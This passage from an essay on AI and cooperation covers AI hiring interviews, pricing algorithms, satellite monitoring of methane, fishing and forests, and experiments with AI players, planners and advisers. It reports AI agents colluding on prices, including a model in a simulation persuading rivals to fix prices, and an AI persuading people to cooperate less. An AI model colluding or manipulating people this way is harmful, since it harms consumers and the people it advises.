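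That experiment compared AI interviews with human ones. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared AI interviews with choosing from résumés alone, which is closer to what an overwhelmed employer does. Some recruiters saw only each candidate's résumé and a computer-generated score based on it, while others also saw a report on an AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the chosen candidates without knowing which recruiter had picked them. Of those chosen with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. There were few finalists, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller. In a second experiment, about 21% of candidates who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interviews, and the jobs were junior technical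 ones, for which résumés are least informative.

Some of the interview's value may come from the fact that about three-quarters of the people invited never completed it. It took 30 to 40 minutes. Even candidates who completed it and failed were more likely to report a new job five months later than those who never completed it (21% against 16%), which suggests that they were searching harder. The interview partly replaces the effort that used to go into a good letter, and the burden falls on applicants.

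Recorded interviews sometimes drive away the applicants an employer most wants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested interviews in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer. These interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for live online interviews, and many of the best-qualified dropped out. Among those who took part, AI scores generally predicted success a year later at least twice as well as human recruiters' scores. An employer may therefore assess applicants much more accurately but have a weaker group to choose from.

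Interviews can also lose their value if applicants use AI to answer the questions. A commenter on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute called the contest between AI-written résumés and AI interviewers an arms race, and doubted that the net result would be positive. Employers can instead pay several applicants to do a small piece of the work, and Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial contracts. Trial work is harder to fake, and many employers will not mind if an applicant uses AI for it, as long as the AI can do the whole job well.

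### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Congestion and lost signals hurt people who are trying to deal with each other, whereas a cartel hurts outsiders. Sellers that use AI may be able to act like a cartel without a mediator or a contract. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 10 a day, and if both charge the low one, each earns 6. A station that undercuts the other earns 15 and leaves its rival with 2. For a single day this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each station earns more by charging the low price whatever the other does, so both charge it and customers benefit.

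Over many days the stations can escape it, as the players in the repeated public goods game could. A station that cuts its price gains 5 on the first day, but loses 4 on every later day if its rival responds by cutting prices too. In this case, though, the stations' cooperation makes drivers pay more.

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs could learn to collude by trial and error. Each program set prices for one firm in a simulated market and could see only recent prices. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. With two firms, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With four firms, they were still more than halfway there. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then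 gradually raised their prices again.

Sceptics pointed out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that never changed. Language models need far fewer. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, and the models reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in their instructions affected the prices they set. When reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales, they set lower prices, though still not fully competitive ones. More recent models can also ask competitors directly to fix prices. In a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business with instructions to make as much money as it could, and it persuaded three competitors to fix their prices.

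There is also some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors, but not at those without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If the software had only helped managers predict demand, stations without rivals should have benefited too.

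Undercutting is less tempting when rivals respond quickly. A station that cuts its price gains 5 if a rival takes a day to notice, but only about 0.2 if software matches the cut within an hour. Ostrom's irrigators kept to their rules partly because their neighbours could see them, and competitors who check each other's prices every minute have the same advantage. Making AI agents more patient, more reliable and quicker to forgive may therefore also make them better at maintaining a cartel.

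Competition law has trouble with this because it mainly forbids agreements, and two programs that separately learn to keep prices high may never have agreed to anything. But programs are easier to investigate than managers in one respect, because an authority can run a copy in a simulated market, force a rival's price down and see whether the program punishes the cut, much as Calvano and colleagues did. Customers could also use their own AI agents. A taxi company's agent might ask each station for a private discount, which would tempt the stations to undercut each other because their rivals wouldn't see the discounts and so couldn't punish them.

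Some groups that buyers or sellers might call cartels deserve more sympathy. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) imagine agents that license writers' and artists' work to AI companies. They list collusion among the dangers and propose legal and technical supervision of the agents. But a writer negotiating alone with a huge AI company has very little bargaining power and might reasonably want to bargain jointly with others, as workers do through a trade union. Whether such cooperation is harmful depends on what people outside the group lose.

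### Which harms will last

A harm is more likely to be temporary if the people it affects can change the rules. Employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting polished letters within weeks, without anyone having to persuade them. Websites can charge agents for visits, and software projects can stop paying for bug reports. Public bodies will probably take longer to adapt, because the law requires them to answer many requests. Congestion could be permanent in places such as courts, where people want a human to decide, because AI can summarise a thousand claims in minutes but can't give a judge more time to hear them.

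The loss for newcomers may also last, because employers who rely on reputation have little reason to worry about the beginners they never hire, and those beginners have no say in how the market works. Cheap, fair tests of ability would help beginners if good applicants are willing to take them.

High prices are the least likely to correct themselves, because the sellers who could lower them profit from them. A new competitor may undercut those sellers, but if its pricing software is as good as theirs, it may soon learn that it earns more by charging high prices too.

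## Does better monitoring change behaviour? Methane, fishing and forests

The five views disagree on three points that evidence can help settle: whether cooperation fails for lack of information, whether people accept AI's help in cooperating, and whether more capable AI agents cooperate better with one another. Satellite monitoring is a good test of the first. Satellites now reveal gas leaks, fishing boats and forest clearings that nobody used to notice, and AI sorts through the images. If people mainly lacked information, they should stop much of this damage soon after learning of it, but if the obstacle is incentives or power, many reports should go unanswered.

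### From a satellite image to an email

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), a free service that warns governments about large methane leaks. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes how it works. Some satellites scan wide areas for high concentrations of methane. Others take images with pixels about 30 metres across, which can narrow the source down to a single facility.

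An AI program looks for possible methane plumes in every new image, and at least two experts independently check each plume. They consider whether it could be cloud or smoke, whether it fits the wind direction, and whether the site has leaked before. Analysts compare the location with maps of oil and gas facilities to work out who probably runs the site. They usually email the government between one and seven days after the satellite detects the plume. Thirty days after the alert, they publish the data, along with whether anyone has replied.

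AI lets UNEP's analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). The AI found 80–85% of the plumes that experts later confirmed. Martin Krause, who directs UNEP's climate work, said that with more satellites in orbit "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them".

That is true only of the biggest leaks. Satellites generally can't detect a source that emits less than about 100 kilograms an hour. In 2025 they detected just over 5 million tonnes of methane from very large events at oil and gas sites, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), while the industry emitted about 81 million tonnes in total.

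### Few replies and fewer repairs

In November 2024 UNEP reported that only 1% of its methane alerts had received a response. Less than a year later, UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) put the rate at just over 12%. Some of the rise may come from a change in how UNEP sends alerts. It used to send one for each plume, but in 2025 it began grouping plumes by source, so one reply can now cover several. By June 2026 the rate had risen to 13%, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UNEP, partners ramp up efforts to address major methane leaks*.

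UNEP counts a response when a government's contact sends information about what happened, even if the gas is still escaping. A country with a low response rate can still be stopping leaks. Progres.Online's *Limited Response to Methane Emissions Notifications in Turkmenistan* reports that Turkmenistan answered only about 20% of its alerts in 2025 but is tied with Kazakhstan for the most leaks stopped, with eight each.

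The fullest account of what happens after an alert comes from UNEP's own team. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that UNEP had sent alerts about more than 1,500 oil and gas sources by early 2026. Governments and operators had explained about 170 of these, and nearly 25 had permanently stopped emitting. Most of the explained plumes came from short events that the rules allowed, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. Some other sources had only a temporary fix, or needed work that would take months or years.

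Operators may be more willing to reply when they have an innocent explanation, so the 1,300 or so unexplained sources could include a higher share of serious leaks. But an unanswered alert isn't necessarily a leak that somebody is refusing to fix.

The number of methane sources stopped had passed 40 by July 2026 and reached 46, in 13 countries, by November, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). In Kazakhstan, workers without special equipment found a leaking valve by sight, sound, smell and soap foam, and replaced it. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak. In Libya, strong winds had blown out a flare meant to burn off waste gas, and the operator relit it about four hours later.

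These repairs are valuable but small compared with the problem. Baker (2026) reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that the first 41 sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. That is about 350,000 tonnes a year, or 0.3% of annual methane emissions from fossil fuels. Some of the sources might have stopped anyway. UNEP's count includes reductions that its system verified but did not prompt, and the largest source to stop in the first half of 2026 was an Iraqi flare whose operators had moved production to a newer facility.

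Faster action would cut emissions much further. The IEA estimates that oil and gas emissions in 2025 would have been about 6 million tonnes lower if every country had dealt with its alerts within the recommended 30 to 90 days.

### Attention, capacity or incentives?

Governments might ignore an alert because nobody reads it, because they lack the means to deal with it, or because they have no reason to act. The remedy is different in each case.

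UNEP asks each government to name an official to receive methane alerts. If a government hasn't named one, UNEP sends the alerts to the country's representative at UNEP and hopes they reach someone who can contact the operator. The IEA found that countries with a named official responded to alerts about nearly a third of sources, while the 14 countries without one responded about 2%. Nine of those 14 never responded at all. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen, which all have named officials, responded almost every time.

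The IEA concludes that naming an official to receive alerts clearly improves the response rate. That may be true, but a government that intends to act on alerts is also more likely to name an official. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that twenty countries already had named officials when the global response rate was 1%. Some of those officials may have been new to the job. UNEP's 2025 list of countries with an official includes the United States, which responded to alerts about only 2% of its 350 sources that year. An official who has no interest in the alerts, or no power over the operators, can ignore them.

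Lack of capacity is an obstacle in many places. The IEA says that regulators often lack staff, training and equipment. UNEP, quoted in New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026), says that low response rates suggest technical barriers in some countries and a low priority for methane in others.

Yemen has far less money and expertise than the United States, and its national oil company has no equipment for detecting methane, but the company investigates every alert. It has begun replacing more than 50 leaking valves at one site and has temporarily shut down fields when repairs failed, though many of Yemen's valves are still leaking. So a country doesn't need much capacity to investigate a leak, but it may need more to finish the repair.

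Operators have more incentive to fix some methane leaks than others. Suppose a valve loses a tonne of methane an hour, a repair costs $20,000, and the operator can sell gas for $150 a tonne. The leak costs the operator $3,600 a day, so the repair pays for itself in less than a week, and the operator may just need to know about the leak. At a remote oil well with no gas pipeline, the operator can't sell the gas, so the same repair might save it nothing. An alert would inform the operator of harm that falls almost entirely on other people.

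A regulator can change that calculation. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, inspectors responding to an alert visited a site and found that the operator was releasing gas without burning it, contrary to its earlier reports. They gave the company two days to produce a permit and ten days to stop the releases and install a remote ignition system. Within a few weeks, satellite images showed a lit flare and no more methane.

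The United States has been weakening its methane rules. The government has extended the deadlines for complying with several of them to January 2027, and Congress has delayed a charge on methane emissions until 2034. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports that in October 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would propose ending its Super Emitter Program, which let approved outside groups report very large leaks and required operators to investigate them. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, has said of the whole problem that "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice". That seems too harsh on a ministry without inspectors, but it fairly describes some of the richest countries that receive alerts.

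### Do fishing bans work?

Fishing at sea was once very hard to monitor. Many large ships broadcast their position by radio, but a captain who wants to fish illegally can switch the transmitter off. Radar satellites can detect ships that aren't broadcasting, even at night or through cloud, and AI can pick out the ones that are probably fishing boats. Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 used this method in marine protected areas (parts of the sea that governments have set aside for conservation), and their results seem to conflict.

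Jennifer Raynor and colleagues studied nearly 1,400 areas where the law bans industrial fishing and found no sign of it in almost four-fifths of them. On average, the areas they studied had about one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre as unprotected coastal waters. Raphaël Seguin of the University of Montpellier and colleagues studied coastal protected areas more generally and found industrial fishing vessels in about half of them. Around two-thirds of those vessels were not publicly broadcasting their position.

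Both results can be true because most protected areas don't ban industrial fishing, so many of the boats in the Montpellier study weren't breaking any rule. Suppose 30 of 100 protected areas ban it and 70 allow at least some. If satellites find fishing boats in 6 of the 30 and 44 of the 70, then half of all the areas contain fishing boats, but four-fifths of the areas that ban industrial fishing contain none.

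In the Montpellier study, an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than the strictness of its protection. The researchers concluded that governments tend to put protected areas where few boats fish anyway. This is politically convenient, because few people object to a ban where there is little fishing. The low number of boats in strictly protected areas therefore does not by itself show that bans work, since those waters might have had nine times fewer boats even without protection.

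A better test is to follow the same waters before and after a ban. In January 2015 Kiribati, a Pacific island nation, banned commercial fishing in a huge area around the Phoenix Islands that tuna fleets had fished heavily. Grant McDermott and colleagues used ships' broadcast positions to compare fishing there with fishing in similar waters nearby. After news of the plan got out, fishing rose to more than double what they would otherwise have expected. It fell almost to zero when the ban took effect.

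The rush before the ban is good evidence that the ban mattered, since captains who expected to ignore it would have had no reason to hurry. The rush also shows that early information can do harm, because the extra fishing equalled about a year and a half of the fishing that the ban later prevented.

In June 2015 Kiribati caught a vessel fishing in the closed area, and its owner paid a $1 million fine and a $1 million goodwill payment. A large fishing vessel is expensive and needs licences from several governments, so its owner has a lot to lose. This may be why strict fishing bans work better than methane alerts. A coastal state can seize a boat that breaks a ban, whereas methane alerts often concern emissions that local rules allow.

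These studies provide little evidence about small boats, which radar often misses. A ban that keeps out foreign trawlers may have no effect on local crews who fish at night from canoes.

### Forests under the same satellites

Rules and rewards have varied much more in forests, which makes it easier to see what monitoring adds. In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a satellite system that spots new clearings in the Amazon and sends their locations to the environmental police. Before then, officers had relied heavily on tip-offs and often arrived after the loggers had left.

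Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha used clouds to measure the effect. The early system couldn't see through them, so officers received fewer alerts from cloudy places and issued fewer fines there. Clouds can also come with rain, which may affect farming directly, so the economists controlled for the weather. This gave them something close to a natural experiment, in which some places escaped attention by chance. They estimated that halving monitoring and enforcement would raise deforestation by 44%, and they found no sign that enforcement had reduced farm output.

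Offenders rarely paid their fines in full. Fast information was valuable because officers who arrived in time could impose other penalties. They could seize or destroy chainsaws, trucks and bulldozers, and bar the owner from using the cleared land.

Monitoring and enforcement depend on each other. For example, suppose a rancher gains 100 by illegally clearing a patch of forest, and the penalty is 500. The table gives the average penalty the rancher can expect.

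| Chance that the authorities notice | If they punish 4% of the cases they notice | If they punish 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 20 |
| 90% | 18 | 180 |

Only the bottom right figure is above 100, so only that combination deters the rancher. Better satellites alone raise the expected penalty from 2 to 18, and better policing alone raises it to 20. A government that made just one of these improvements might conclude that it was useless.

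Brazil's recent history fits this pattern. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012. Satellite monitoring and policing contributed, but so did lower prices for soya and beef and limits on credit for farmers who broke the law. By 2021 clearing had risen to about 13,000 square kilometres, although the satellites had improved. President Jair Bolsonaro's government had weakened enforcement, and in 2019 it dismissed the head of the space agency after a public argument over the agency's deforestation figures. Enforcement recovered under the next president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and clearing fell to about 5,800 square kilometres in 2025.

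People also adapt to being watched. The early satellite system had trouble detecting clearings smaller than about 25 hectares, and small clearings grew as a share of the total. Some of this shift may have been deliberate evasion, which sharper satellites can reduce.

### Giving the information to villagers

Alerts can also go to people who live in the forest. Tara Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen tested this with 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, 39 of them randomly chosen to take part. Each of the 39 chose three members to learn to use satellite alerts and go on patrol, and the programme paid these monitors for their work. Many villages had poor internet access, so couriers brought the latest alerts upriver each month on USB drives. The monitors loaded them onto a smartphone, checked the sites and reported to a village assembly, which decided whether to confront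 the people responsible or call the authorities.

In the first year, these communities lost about 52% less forest than the others. In the second year they lost about 21% less, but that difference is less certain statistically. The largest reductions were in the communities that faced the greatest threat. Every participating community received the alerts, training and pay together, so the trial can't show how much the alerts would have achieved alone.

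The Peruvian trial was one of six that a larger team, also led by Slough, reported together in 2021. The trials in Peru, Liberia and Uganda concerned forests, and those in Brazil, China and Costa Rica concerned water. Researchers worked with governments and charities to introduce monitoring by local people in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 monitored regularly for the year. On average, monitoring reduced use of the shared resource and improved people's knowledge of it, though only modestly.

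Outsiders introduced the monitoring and it still helped, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to spread the practices Ostrom found in long-lasting commons. But Ostrom's communities also had graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, while the six trials mainly added monitoring. That could explain why the average effect was small. One year may also have been too short for villagers to turn what they learned into new rules.

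Fanny Moffette and colleagues came closer to testing information by itself. They studied 22 tropical countries after free deforestation alerts became available online. In African areas where people had subscribed to the alerts, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% compared with earlier years. They found no such effect in South America or Asia. Subscribers chose to sign up, and many worked for governments or conservation groups that may have been stepping up their efforts anyway, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. It still suggests that free information can help when recipients are already looking for a way to act.

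### What has to come with an alert

In some of these cases, information alone is enough to change behaviour, as the most hopeful view of AI holds. The operator in Kazakhstan replaced a valve after learning that it leaked, without being threatened or paid. Better detection will find more such leaks, and emailing the operators costs little. But companies leave many repairs undone that would pay for themselves, and an alert may not change that where managers earn bonuses for producing more oil.

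When a repair doesn't pay for itself, an alert needs to reach somebody who suffers from the harm or has a duty to stop it, and who can act against the person responsible. The Peruvian villagers had a strong interest in stopping outsiders from cutting down their trees, and their assembly could act. Brazil's police could destroy a bulldozer. When a country has no named official to receive methane alerts, the representative who gets them may have neither a stake in stopping the leak nor any power over the company.

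Governments can create that power by law. Kazakhstan is drafting rules that would require operators to respond when satellites detect a large leak. Officials could then threaten operators with a penalty, but they would still need inspectors to check operators' replies, as officials in Neuquén did.

Buyers can also apply pressure when the seller's government won't. From 2030 the European Union will require imported oil, gas and coal to meet a limit on the methane released in producing them. An exporter that ignores an alert could then lose a customer. The IEA estimates that if the fuel imported by the EU, Britain, China, Japan and South Korea met the best achievable standard, emissions would fall by more than 12 million tonnes a year. Each year's cut would be about ten times what the first 41 sources on UNEP's list released in more than three years. But exporters may send their cleanest gas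 to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, so the limit will work much better if other large importers adopt it too. Persuading them is another problem of cooperation, and satellites can help only by showing which exporters report their emissions truthfully.

Satellite monitoring can't keep a rule in place if the government no longer wants it. In 2021 Kiribati announced that it would reopen the Phoenix Islands to commercial fishing because it wanted the licence fees. The ban had worked, but it cost a poor country money while much of the benefit went to others. A payment for keeping the area closed might have done more to save the ban than another satellite. But Brazil's satellites kept recording deforestation through the years of weak enforcement, so the government that took office in 2023 could send officers to the right places without rebuilding the system.

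## Do people cooperate more when AI advises, mediates or takes part?

A satellite alert leaves people to decide what to do, but some researchers have brought AI into the decision itself. They have had it play alongside people, choose their partners, write their rules, advise them and draft joint statements for them. With this help, some groups cooperated much more, others did not cooperate more at all, and a few did worse. Much depended on the AI's role and on whether the group faced a coordination problem or a social dilemma.

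### Bots that play alongside people

In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment with 4,000 people in 230 groups. Each group formed a network of 20 positions, and players could see only those they were linked to. Everyone picked one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour. Although players have to differ from their neighbours instead of matching them, this is a coordination problem, because a solution suits everybody and nobody gains by spoiling it.

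Groups could easily get stuck. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Neither can reduce the number of clashes by changing colour. One of their neighbours has to change first, but that neighbour may have no clash and so no reason to change.

In most of the groups, simple programs (bots) held three of the positions. The most useful bots usually picked the colour that clashed least with their neighbours, but picked at random one time in ten. When these bots sat at the centre of the network, they cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. Their random choices moved the group out of arrangements that were nearly right.

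A group of free riders is stuck for a different reason, because each member is doing what is best for themselves. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied this kind of social dilemma by having 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three, with a bot as the fourth player. Some bots gave all 100 of their tokens every round, some matched the group's previous average, and some gave nothing. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and let the others think it was a person.

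The label made almost no difference. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by less than one token, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five. More surprisingly, the bot's behaviour made little difference either. Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40, whether the bot was generous or a free rider. Each token in the fund paid 0.375 to every player, so a fully generous bot gave each person 37.5 tokens a round, but this did little to raise people's own contributions.

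One reason may be that players saw only the group's total, as with many real public goods, so they couldn't tell who had given what. A bot can set an example only if people notice what it does. The result may also depend on humans being in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues point to work by Makovi and colleagues, who found that people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines, an effect they called a "machine penalty". Punishment alone did not close the gap, which closed only when players could both reward and punish one another.

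Bots can do better in pairs, where each player sees exactly what the other does. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. People cooperated more with bots than with other people, but not when they were told that the bot was a bot. A company that wanted to keep this advantage would have to deceive its customers, which could undermine trust.

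### Choosing who plays with whom

Bots have increased cooperation in social dilemmas much more by changing who is connected to whom. In a 2020 experiment, Shirado and Christakis put 1,024 people into 64 networks, where players could help their neighbours at a cost to themselves. In some networks, bots intervened when people were choosing partners. Shirado (2025), in *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, calls them "defriending bots". Cooperation, which usually declines in such games, rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Bots that only played tit-for-tat (cooperating with those who had cooperated before) were less effective.

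In 2023, Kevin McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to do a similar job. Their "social planner", trained on simulated games, recommended which links to make or break in groups of 16 people playing for real money. Groups with the planner finished with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed.

The planner moved free riders into small neighbourhoods full of cooperators, which gave them a reason to improve because they now had good partners they might lose. The more obvious strategy of cutting free riders off from everyone else protects the cooperators but gives the free riders no such reason.

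Some of that 35-percentage-point gap probably has nothing to do with AI. Experiments without AI had already shown that people cooperate more when they can drop partners who exploit them, so a network with fixed links is a weak baseline. But McKee and colleagues also tested older strategies for rearranging links, in another 24 sessions, and the planner's conciliatory approach was new.

These are still the most impressive results for AI in a social dilemma. They rely on the penalty of losing a partner rather than on changing anyone's character, and the person who leaves gives up much less than someone who pays to impose a fine. The method needs a setting where people deal with particular partners and can switch, such as a marketplace, a workplace or an online forum. It's harder to see how it would work for the atmosphere, because countries that stop trading with a polluter still share its air.

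### Rules that an AI designed

A more ambitious idea is to let AI choose the payoffs. Raphael Koster and colleagues, also at DeepMind, did this in 2022 with a game about sharing. Four players received coins, often 10 for one player and fewer for the others. Each decided how many to put into a fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among the players.

The choice of rule determines whether the players face a dilemma. Suppose one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each. The table shows what a player ends up with after giving or keeping everything, if everyone else gives everything.

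| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player gives / keeps | Poor player gives / keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 / 12.4 | 6.4 / 7.6 |
| By number of coins given | 16 / 10 | 3.2 / 2 |
| By the share of their own coins that players gave | 6.4 / 10 | 6.4 / 2 |

Under equal division, each player does better by keeping their coins. Dividing the fund according to coins given removes the dilemma, but the rich player ends up with five times as much as the others. The last rule is generous to poor players who contribute, but it gives the rich player a good reason to keep everything, which would leave little in the fund.

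Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that players would vote for, and trained an AI to find one in four steps.

1. They recruited people to play the game under various rules and recorded what they gave and how they voted.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these players. Given the history of a game, each simulated player would contribute and vote roughly as a person would.
3. They had another network divide the fund in a huge number of simulated games. After each batch, they adjusted the network towards whatever had won it more of the simulated votes.
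4. They tried the resulting rule on new people, who played under it and under a rule that humans had designed, then voted on which to use in a further game. The researchers could add this new data to the old and train again.

The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules in the table. It mostly paid people according to the share of their own coins they had given, but a player who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. This helped poorer players and imposed a stiff penalty on free riding.

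Winning votes and getting people to cooperate are slightly different goals. When one player in four is rich, a rule can win by taking from that player to please the other three. It can't take too much, because there is less to share if the rich player stops contributing. But in a real election, the poor might also want to protect a minority that has no such leverage, and training an AI only to win votes doesn't reward it for protecting that minority.

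In a second experiment, which Koster and colleagues published in 2025, players shared a pool of money and faced a social dilemma much like that of a fishery. Each round, an AI planner decided how much to give each player. Players could keep what they received or send it back, and whatever they sent back grew before it returned to the pool. If too many people kept the money, the pool ran out and everyone lost their income.

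The researchers again trained neural networks to play like people and let the AI practise on those networks, but this time they rewarded it for the total amount that players earned. It learned to be generous when the pool was full and careful when the pool was low. When players kept too much, it gave them less for a while and then let them back in.

For example, suppose the pool holds 40, there are four players, and returned money grows by 40%. If the planner gives each player 10 and all four return it, the pool grows to 56. If one player always keeps the money, it reaches only 42. If the planner gives that player 2 and leaves the other 8 in the pool, it reaches 50, and the free rider gets only 2 instead of 10. A permanent ban would also protect the pool, but the group would lose whatever the player might have returned after reforming.

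With real people, the AI's policy produced a larger total than the simple rules the researchers compared it with, and shared it more equally. The AI had learned to use something like the mild, temporary penalties that Ostrom found in Valencia and elsewhere. The researchers then studied its policy and wrote a simpler rule that did much the same, and players preferred the rule they could understand. A short rule like this is probably a better model for real institutions than leaving a neural network in charge, because people can argue about it before they adopt it.

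Both experiments depend on simulated players behaving like real ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a short game when the simulation learned from people playing it. But taxpayers have years to look for loopholes and accountants to help them, so a policy that works on simulations of this year's taxpayers may fail next year. The AI also had complete control of the money. No government would give an AI that much control over a national budget, and people sharing a fishery would first have to agree on who may take fish from whom.

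### What a chatbot advises

Most people are much more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to live under rules it designed. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) checked what advice people would get. They posed as players and described two four-player games to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast, 100 times each.

The first was the public goods game described at the beginning, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 to each player. The second was a weakest-link game, which works like a joint report that is only as good as its worst chapter. Each player has 20 hours and decides how many to spend on a shared project. Each hour a player keeps is worth 1 to that player, and every player gets 1.6 for each hour put in by the member who contributed least. If all four put in 20 hours, each ends with 32, and nobody gains by doing less. If nobody puts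 in any, each ends with 20. A player who puts in 20 while someone else puts in none gets 0. This is a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt.

| | ChatGPT 5.3 Instant | Gemini 3 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game: give nothing | 95 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Weakest-link game: put in nothing | 81 of 100 | – |
| Weakest-link game: put in all 20 hours | 11 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

In the public goods game, ChatGPT usually gave the textbook advice for a selfish player. Gemini recommended giving all 20 tokens slightly more often than giving none. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT's advice was safe but would usually have cost a group a lot of money. Mixed advice would be even worse for some players. If three players follow Gemini's usual recommendation and the fourth follows ChatGPT's, the three who worked get nothing and the fourth gets 20. An adviser can help with a coordination problem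 only if everyone gets the same advice and knows it.

In experiments, AI advisers have mostly done little to increase cooperation. One example is a 2026 working paper by Qiao, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination*. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, cite it among several studies where AI had little or no effect on cooperation. They suspect this is because many of the assistants tried to fill gaps in what players knew or to improve their strategic reasoning. Moir's announcement of the best joint plan had failed in much the same way decades earlier. One exception is an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan, described by Atella-Suri and Kube, in which advice from AI made people more generous, including in a public goods game, though advice from humans seemed to work better.

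### Persuasion for good and ill

Møller and colleagues tried persuasion instead of information. They recruited 1,283 people online to play in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, everyone received 10 tokens and chose how many to give towards preventing an imaginary flood. A group of five needed to give 30 tokens. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept.

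Some players simply chose how much to give. Others made a first choice, read a fixed message in favour of giving, and then chose again. The rest talked to an AI for at least 30 seconds before their final choice. The AI tried to persuade some of them to give more and others to give less. In half the AI groups, it also tailored its arguments to each player's personality. For example, it talked to cooperative players about duty and to individualistic players about protecting their own money.

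| What players had | Average contribution | Rounds (of 5) in which the group reached its target | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| AI arguing for more | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| AI arguing for more, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| AI arguing for less | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| AI arguing for less, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

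The helpful AI raised contributions by only about a third of a token, but groups reached their target in about half a round more on average. Five players giving 6.30 tokens each contribute 31.5, barely above the 30 they need, so small changes in contributions determine whether many groups reach the target.

The game was also fairly favourable to an AI trying to promote cooperation. If the other four players each give 6, a selfish player should give 6 too, and keep 4 for certain. Giving nothing would leave 10 tokens with only a 20% chance of keeping them, worth 2 on average. So everyone giving 6 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing. The danger point turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The AI only had to persuade people to do what would benefit them if others did it too, whereas in an ordinary public goods game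 it would have to persuade them to lose money.

Even so, the benefit was strongest in the first round and then faded, although the AI kept talking to players before every decision. The effect of the selfish AI lasted through all five rounds. Møller and colleagues worry about this difference because it suggests that deliberately breaking up cooperation is easier than building it.

They may be right, but the comparison was not quite fair. The selfish AI typically suggested cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, while the helpful one suggested adding about one. There was also more room for harm than for help, because groups without any message already succeeded in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds. A perfect adviser could add at most 1.25 successful rounds, while the worst could take away all 3.75. A game in which most groups fail without advice would better test whether the difference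 is real.

Players who listened to the selfish AI ended up worse off. Those who got its tailored arguments earned 28% less than players who got no message. Some seem to have thought they were being clever. One wrote, "since it was 31 last time at 8, 7 may still work", which might have been true if nobody else in the group had the same idea.

### Statements that everyone can accept

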